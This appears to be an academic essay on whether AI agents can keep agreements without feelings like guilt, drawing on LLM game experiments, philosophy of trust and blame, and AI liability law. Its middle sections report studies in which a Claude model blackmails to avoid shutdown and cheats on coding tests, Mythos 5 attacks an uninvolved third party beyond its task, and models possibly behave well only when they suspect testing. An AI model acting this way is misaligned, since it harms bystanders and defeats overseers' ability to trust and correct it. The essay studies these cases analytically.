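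Some agents became more reliable with repetition. In the fishery game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke 95 per cent of its announcements in the first round and 41 per cent by the end. Every agent saw what the others had done and rated how much it trusted them, so prudence could explain the improvement. None of these games hid the agents' actions from one another, so they don't show what the agents would do if nobody could ever find out.

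Mixed groups had the further problem that only some models treated announcements as commitments, and a group can't share a practice of promising unless its members agree on what counts as a promise. This difference led some models to earn more than others from the first round, and the gap lasted through all ten.

An agent can also look committed because it fails to notice a chance to cheat. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had small models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family play a public goods game over several rounds. People's contributions usually decline in this game, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, and they didn't drop even when the prompt identified the last round. The models did contribute more when the game had no fixed end, so they responded to the type of game, but apparently not to which round they were in. Teo notes that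 in Affonso's 2026 benchmark of 25 models, play collapsed into defection in the last round. Cooperation that depends on poor foresight may disappear as models improve.

### Who pays to punish

People often spend their own money to punish free-riders, and resentment is a plausible reason why. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether language models do the same. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the total equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or take three away.

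| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not given | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o kept contributing with almost no punishment. This suggests that a group can cooperate without anything like resentment, but these groups had no free-riders to punish. A better test would add an agent that persistently free-rides and see whether the others would give up some of their own payoff to stop it.

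The models in the last three rows reason step by step before answering. They free-rode more, as one would expect if better calculation helps an agent notice the temptation to free-ride. But reasoning need not have this effect in every model, because developers can also train a model's dispositions. In a three-player public goods game, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that Claude stayed cooperative even when the prompt described it as selfish, while GPT-4o followed whatever personality it was given.

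### Adding guilt, empathy or a mood

Hughes and colleagues gave artificial agents the model of unequal outcomes that Krajbich's team had earlier fitted to the choices of brain-injured patients. The model has an envy term for being behind and a guilt term for being ahead. The guilt term helped in a game where someone had to clean a river before anyone's apples would grow. The envy term worked better in the orchard game, because agents with it fined those who took too much.

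So terms named after emotions can help agents cooperate, and which one helps depends on the problem. But both terms respond to unequal earnings, whether or not an agent broke a rule. An agent that got ahead by luck would lose reward just as if it had cheated its way ahead, and an agent that cheated without getting ahead would lose nothing. In the evolutionary models of guilt, by contrast, an agent incurs the penalty when it defects.

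Designers can add empathy to an agent's reward in a similar way. In 2019 Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman built a learning agent that estimated how good it would be for itself to be in another agent's position. It added this estimate to its reward and did less harm to others in simple grid worlds. This is closer to cognitive empathy combined with Railton's weight *w* than to sharing another's feelings. The estimate is misleading when the other agent has different goals.

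In 2024, Mikhail Mozikov and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play bargaining and cooperation games with prompts that described anger, sadness, happiness, disgust or fear. GPT-3.5 changed its play much as people do, at least in bargaining. The emotions had little effect on GPT-4's play, although anger could disrupt it. A model given a prompt about an angry player can respond by writing what such a player would do, so the results are better evidence of what it has learned about anger than of any anger of its own.

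A prompt can also supply concern for others without mentioning emotion. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which two players take turns, and either can end it by taking three quarters of the pot. By default, several models took the money at most turns. The experimenters then gave models a "social value orientation", which specifies how much weight to put on the other player's earnings. This prompt expresses Railton's *w* in words, but it doesn't describe any state that a breach would trigger.

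### Emotion patterns inside a language model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in the workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted what all the emotions had in common, which left a pattern for each one. The guilt pattern, for instance, responds to a message from someone who forgot their mother's birthday.

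The researchers could then add a pattern to the model's activity, or subtract it, and see what changed. In one test, the model played an office assistant that was about to be shut down and had learned that the person responsible was having an affair. It used blackmail in 72 per cent of runs when they added the desperation pattern, and in none when they added the calm pattern. In another test, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with desperation subtracted to about 70 per cent with it added. Sometimes, when they added desperation, the model cheated without showing any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

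These are functional effects, since changing the pattern changed whether the model kept to the rules. They don't all favour sentimentalism. Desperation made conduct worse, and happiness and sadness both reduced blackmail. The result that best supports sentimentalism is that subtracting nervousness increased blackmail and left the model expressing few moral reservations. A human crew that wasn't nervous about the harbour's reaction might behave similarly, although nervousness is not guilt. The detailed tests concentrated on desperation and calm and did not measure whether the guilt pattern helps a model keep an agreement.

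The patterns also differ from guilt in how long they last. A guilty crew can stay preoccupied with a breach until it makes amends. The patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, including the emotions of other people and fictional characters. Because the model can look back at earlier text, it may be able to keep track of an unrepaired wrong, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting internal state that does this.

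They also stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything. A model needs some representation of desperation to predict what a desperate person will write next, just as a novelist needs to understand panic, but not feel it, to describe it. The steering tests show that this representation affects what the model does, but that is evidence of feeling only to someone who already thinks that affecting behavior in this way is enough for feeling.

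### Knowing that an attack is harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

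Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They added as many as sixteen pieces of information to the model's notes, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But the additions did not change how often it attacked. With all sixteen, it continued in all 25 replays.

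The model may have lacked concern for the person it was attacking. It could report that the attack would harm someone, as a psychopathic offender can report that an act is wrong, but the harm may not have influenced its decision. In support of this reading, an explicit instruction not to attack cut the number of attacks in 25 replays from 25 to 3, whereas facts about harm had not reduced it. In a wider set of simulated tasks, Mythos 5 also gave mainly practical obstacles as its reasons for holding back, rather than harm to others or the limits of its task.

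Alternatively, its self-regulation may have failed. The model could make the right judgement but did not apply it during a long and difficult task. In many of the attacks, its written reasoning did not mention possible harm. In other cases, the model argued that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many real programmers do. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured this conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task. An agent with no concern for others would not need such excuses, although a model might also produce them because people do.

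The experimenters could test whether the model failed to regulate itself or lacked concern by adding its own judgment that the attack would be wrong to its notes just before it acted. If the problem is self-regulation, the reminder should reduce the attacks, as reminding an impulsive skipper of the agreement might help. It should have little effect if the model lacks concern. Neither explanation shows that the model needed a feeling, because giving more weight to harm or having a more reliable check could also have stopped the attack.

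Newer Claude models attempted fewer attacks. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, which may explain their lower rates. OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend, with rates of 0, 7 and 32 per cent over three successive models. The last, GPT-6 Astra, usually reasoned that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its rate is hard to interpret.

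### Learning from people who feel

All these language models learned from text written by people with emotions, which is full of apologies, grudges, loyal friends and arguments about fairness. A model can learn to keep a promise from such examples even if it has nothing like the guilt or loyalty that led people to keep theirs. Developers then usually train it further to behave in ways people approve of. Like Acme, the company that hired people who understood guilt, the model may be relying on other people's feelings, so its cooperation is not a clear case of following norms without emotion.

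The confound also makes failures hard to interpret. A model that breaks a commitment might do so because it lacks guilt, or because its training data includes many examples of cheating and the prompt makes the game look like a situation where people cheat.

Reinforcement-learning agents that aren't trained on human text avoid this problem, but their designers usually supply the relevant motives. In 2022 Raphael Köster, Joel Leibo and colleagues simulated agents foraging for berries, some of them poisonous with a delayed effect. Eating a forbidden berry marked an agent as an offender, and other agents earned reward for punishing it. The group learned to avoid the poison better with this rule than without it, and better still when the rule also banned a harmless berry, because the agents had more practice at enforcement. The agents learned to follow and enforce the rule, but the experimenters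 had made punishment rewarding, so the study can't show whether agents would enforce rules without a built-in reward for doing so.

### A cleaner experiment

Researchers could use existing methods to have language models make an agreement, give them a chance to break it unseen, and subtract the guilt pattern in half the runs. If the models still kept the agreement without the pattern, that would count against the view that they need functional guilt to do so. If they broke it, the result would be ambiguous. Guilt may include the thought of having done wrong, so removing the pattern could also damage the models' understanding of what they had agreed to. The researchers would therefore have to check that the models could still recognise a breach.

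To avoid the confound from human text, researchers would need agents that had never been trained on any. The agents would share a fishery and earn reward only for their own catch. They would have memory, foresight, a way to signal each other and the ability to make commitments that are hard to undo. A second population would be the same except for one added state, which starts when an agent breaks an agreement, competes with its other goals and fades once it has repaired the damage. Some catches would be hidden from the other agents.

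The researchers would then look for signs that the agents are following a norm. They could let the agents agree to lower the limit from forty crates to thirty and see whether each agent follows the agreement or only its old habit. They could also check whether agents complain about a breach but drop the complaint if a faulty scale caused it, and whether the offender changes its conduct after a complaint.

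If the population without the added state did all this as well as the population with it, even when unobserved, that would be strong evidence against the universal claim that norms require emotions. The researchers would still have to examine the agents' internal states, because training might have produced a state that plays guilt's role without anyone designing it. If it had, the result would support the view that norms depend on functional guilt, but would leave open whether anyone has to feel it.

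## Trusting, blaming and sanctioning agents without feelings

Suppose an autopilot replaces one of the four human crews. It keeps to the limit of forty crates even in fog, answers complaints and feels nothing. The other three crews still have to decide whether to trust it, what to do if it lands sixty, and whether they owe it anything in return.

### Betrayed, let down or disappointed

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. Her example was Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who are said to have set their clocks by his punctual daily walk. If Kant overslept, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since he had never undertaken to keep time for them. When we trust someone, Baier thought, we depend on their goodwill and not only on their habits, so trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

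Kiener's objection to Railton rests on a contrast of this kind, and it implies that Railton's "trust" amounts to less than the trust between parties to a social contract. Railton's wording fits that reading, since he told Devolder that honest signals between people and self-driving cars create "trust or confidence", as if the two were interchangeable.

But Baier's phrase also has a middle term, "let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers have ignored it. Unlike Kant on his walk, the autopilot made an agreement, and the other crews held back in return. If it takes sixty crates, it seems right to say that it has let them down, even if "betrayed" is too strong.

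Whether an unfeeling agent could also betray us depends on why machines are supposed to be incapable of betrayal. Kiener's reason is that we reserve trust for full moral agents. On that view, the lack of feeling matters only if full moral agency requires feeling. Anyone who denies that it does should accept that an unfeeling agent could betray us. Someone who thinks goodwill requires warm feelings will disagree.

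Baier also noted that trusting people usually means leaving them some discretion. Suppose a crew goes ashore in a gale and leaves the autopilot in charge of its nets. The autopilot may have to cut the nets loose to save a boat, and no list of instructions covers every gale. The crew can study how the autopilot behaved in earlier storms, but in a new storm they also need it to give weight to what the nets are worth to their owners. If it does, the thinner kind of trust gives the crew most of what they wanted.

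### Holding a machine responsible

Kiener also objects that the parties to a contract must be able to hold each other to account. Railton agreed that AI systems are not yet accountable in any moral sense. Gogoshin, in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), argues that the standard for moral accountability is lower than philosophers suppose. Suppose a friend promises to help you move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. Your resentment stings, which makes him less likely to do it again but may not make him care about promises. You usually can't see his reasons anyway. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame track, and train, the capacity to behave reliably as norms require. A robot with that capacity would be responsible enough to belong to the moral community. It could acquire the capacity through its design, without the sting that people need to learn.

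Gogoshin accepts that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity, which has the odd consequence that nobody could hold the worst offender among the harbour's skippers responsible. The theory also gives little weight to excuses, although we do want to know whether someone was pushed. Gogoshin replies that we tend to ask only after something has gone wrong, and that people then make up flattering explanations. That is often true of people, but engineers can examine an autopilot's logs and, to some extent, its internal states, so they have less reason to judge it by behaviour alone.

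Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, instead extends Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to machines. On Gogoshin's summary, each kind depends on a different feature of an agent, and a machine with any of these features is responsible in that respect. If the autopilot lands sixty crates, the crews can assess its character by asking whether the catch reflects a settled disposition or a faulty scale. They can ask it to defend the judgement that the extra fish were worth a breach. They can also ask whether it had any regard for them, which is the feature a machine is most likely to lack. Tigard's approach is more useful to the crews than a single threshold for responsibility, because the answers call for different responses. A bad disposition may need retraining, whereas the autopilot might correct a bad judgement itself once someone has shown it the mistake.

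### Penalties that nobody suffers

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that penalties can work without hurting or frightening an agent, as long as it pursues goals. A capable agent will tend to avoid a breach that leaves it further from its goals, whether or not it feels anything when it fails. The crews could penalize the autopilot by taking its deposit, excluding it from next season's agreement or having its software retrained.

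The earlier rule, that a deposit must exceed 2/*x* when *x* is the chance of catching a cheat, assumed that honest boats keep their deposits. Suppose the harbourmaster mistakenly takes an honest boat's deposit with probability *y*. Cheating then raises the risk of losing the deposit by only *x* − *y*, so the deposit must exceed 2/(*x* − *y*). If *x* is 1/2 and *y* is 1/4, the deposit must be above 8 units instead of 4.

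Semler holds in a thesis that machines without consciousness have no rights or welfare, so we may punish them in whatever way gives the best results. That might include destroying them or punishing them for wrongs they haven't committed. Even if only results matter, punishing innocent machines would usually be a mistake, because it reduces what a machine gains by being honest.

Exclusion is harder to enforce against software than against people, because an owner can copy the software or register it under a new name the next morning. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal form, the A-corp, to address the problem of identifying AI agents. The crews could also make every newcomer wait before joining the agreement, earning 1 unit a night instead of 3. Suppose the crews notice every breach, and each night has a nine-in-ten chance of being followed by another. A renamed cheat then loses 1.8 units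 on average from a one-night wait, which is less than the 2 it gained by cheating. It loses 3.42 from a two-night wait, which is more than it gained. Honest newcomers would have to wait as well.

Retraining goes further than either, because it changes what the agent is disposed to do. It is also hard to check whether retraining has worked, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test, as the experiments on Claude models suggested. A crew that only retrains the autopilot takes what Strawson called the objective attitude, treating it as something to manage. The crew would treat it as a party to the agreement by putting a complaint to it before retraining it, and dropping the complaint if the scales were faulty.

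The autopilot could also make a partial apology. It could admit the breach, accept that the complaint was fair, hand over the extra fish and explain what it will do differently. Semler allows that such an agent might sincerely express a kind of regret, a wish that it had acted otherwise. It could not sincerely say that it feels terrible. A designer who made it say so, because customers forgive more readily when they hear it, would add a deception to the original wrong.

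### What punishment would leave out

In 2016 John Danaher called it a "retribution gap" when people want a wrongdoer punished but the wrongdoer is a robot, which isn't a fit target for punishment. Semler sees a similar gap when a company spills oil and no individual is to blame, which recalls the public's frustration with BP. Gogoshin adds that people who get no satisfaction from blaming a machine may scapegoat a human who did little wrong.

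Some people want an acknowledgement of what they suffered, which is the wish for remorse that Shoemaker described. A retributivist instead wants the wrongdoer to suffer because it deserves to. But if the autopilot can't suffer, it is not obvious that it can deserve to. If it can't deserve to, nobody has escaped a deserved punishment. The crews would have an unsatisfied wish, perhaps a strong one, but no injustice would remain. A retributivist could reply that the autopilot deserves something it can never receive, but would need an argument for this beyond the crews' wish.

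Gogoshin is suspicious of this wish, which people share with some other primates and which feeds cycles of revenge. People also often fail to get satisfaction from human wrongdoers, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder. For both cases, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that compensate victims and help wrongdoers make amends, or make amends on their behalf. One example would be a harbour fund that paid the other crews at once and then recovered the money. Some people would still be angry, but Gogoshin suggests they would be less so if they had a real say beforehand in which jobs to give to machines.

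### Borrowing from a lender that feels nothing

The crews may have obligations in the other direction too. Railton asked Devolder to imagine an artificial trader that does some deals on its own account and builds up savings. You borrow money from it, promise to pay it back, and don't. Railton was not sure this was harmless, and he was not just thinking of other humans who might suffer. The lender dealt honestly with you and expected you to repay it, but you didn't reciprocate, which seemed unfair to him. He could not see what your private experiences had to do with the fairness of the deal.

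Part of the intuition may come from the harm to other borrowers. If the machine lends £1,000 to each of many people and one in ten never repays, it must charge each of the others about £111 extra to recover its money. Railton's example of a driver who feints at a self-driving car to squeeze in ahead of it is similar. If many drivers did this, the cars would learn to block them, and junctions would jam for everybody. These are good reasons to be honest with machines, but they would hold even if only people mattered.

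To isolate Railton's stronger claim, suppose that this is the lender's last loan. The lender's operators will delete it and its savings tomorrow, and nobody will ever know that you kept the money. Railton also said that part of what we mean by an obligation is that there is a penalty for breaking it, but this loan carries none. Hart's distinction between being obliged and having an obligation suggests that the missing penalty doesn't settle whether you have an obligation to repay. The only remaining objection to keeping the money is that it would be unfair.

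If you borrow money from an agent without feelings, and it can make a joint commitment, Gilbert would probably say that you owe the money, because you can't cancel the commitment alone. She would not call this a moral obligation. Semler holds that an unfeeling moral agent can wrong us but we can't wrong it, which implies that you wouldn't wrong the lender by not repaying. Semler also holds that such an agent would have to sacrifice itself to save a person from even a minor violation of their rights.

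That makes the contract strangely one-sided, since a lender of this sort would wrong you by overcharging you a pound, but you could keep the whole thousand without wronging it. Semler reaches this asymmetry by assuming, without defending the claim, that only conscious beings have moral status. Semler acknowledges that some philosophers reject this, and that Kantians in particular may think we can wrong any moral agent. Railton needs a weaker claim than the Kantian one, since his lender isn't a full moral agent. He has to show that keeping faith with someone is enough to earn fair treatment, which brings back the dispute over whether anything can be good or bad for a machine.

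### A mechanic and a commander

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that even if a machine became a full moral agent, we could still have reason to prefer a human being for some moral decisions. Semler calls the opposing view "Indifference". Unfeeling moral agents would differ from us in two ways. They couldn't be wronged, which is the asymmetry in the loan case, and they would at most have states that function like our emotions without being felt. Semler thinks these differences limit the relationships such agents can have with us and the ways we can hold them responsible.

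In one of Semler's cases, Mel's car has broken down and she asks the mechanic to move her up the queue because her cat is ill at home. The mechanic has to weigh her request against the claims of other customers. Mel is entitled to a fair hearing, and perhaps to compensation if she doesn't get one. She doesn't need the mechanic to feel anything, so an artificial moral agent would serve her just as well.

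In the other case, Eleanor is a soldier, and her commander must decide whether to send her on an operation that might kill her. Semler thinks it matters that the commander is human. A military unit depends on a feeling of solidarity among its members, which a machine can't return. We also expect a commander to feel the weight of the decision and to live with it afterwards.

The second case is persuasive partly because Semler assumes the human and the machine are equally competent. If the machine would bring more soldiers home, Eleanor might well choose it. The argument gives a reason to prefer a human commander but doesn't establish how many additional lives saved would outweigh that reason. It also applies to human commanders. If feeling the weight of decisions is part of the job, a commander numbed by years of war falls short too, even though they may decide well.

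Semler would also keep such agents off juries, partly because a juror should be someone who could one day be in the defendant's place. This reason depends less on feeling than the others. Suppose the harbour sets up a panel to judge breaches of the catch limit. An autopilot bound by the same limit, with its own deposit at risk, could later come before the panel as a defendant, whereas a retired skipper could not. Although the autopilot could not share a guilty crew's shame, any rule it set while serving on the panel would also apply to it.

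### Who answers for the machine

Pope Leo XIV (2026) insisted in his 30 October address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, that machines are tools and not persons. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity.

In the harbour, for example, an owner could tell an autopilot to maximise its catch, register it as a party in its own right and give it a deposit of 10 units. If the autopilot then fishes out the bay and the other crews lose 50, they can collect only the 10. Nobody owes them the other 40, and the owner keeps the profits of earlier seasons.

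But the owner escapes liability only because the rules let the autopilot be liable instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a legal system in which AI agents can transact while every obligation falls on a legal person. Nobody can register an agent whose ownership is unclear, and an agent detached from its owner loses its authority when its credentials expire. In that system, the autopilot could agree to the limit, and the owner would owe the 50.

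Legal personhood might not have to shift blame either. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that companies and trusts already have legal agency without any experiences, because this is useful for structuring liability and making long-term contracts. An agent's lack of feeling is therefore no bar to legal standing. But people do sometimes hide behind companies, so protection for victims has to come from other rules, such as minimum deposits and liability for owners. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that some advocates of personhood even expect it to close gaps in accountability, by making the system that did the harm liable for it.

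The case for holding an agent itself liable is strongest when it has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents that outlive their creators, or that run on code from contributors all over the world. It compares them with ships, which the authorities can arrest and a claimant can sue directly. Railton's lender, trading for itself, might be such an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* would refuse to register it, which would protect future customers but not compensate anyone the lender had already cheated. A right to seize the lender's savings would help those victims more than a search for a long-dead programmer. The law would still have to stop owners from abandoning their machines on paper to escape their debts.
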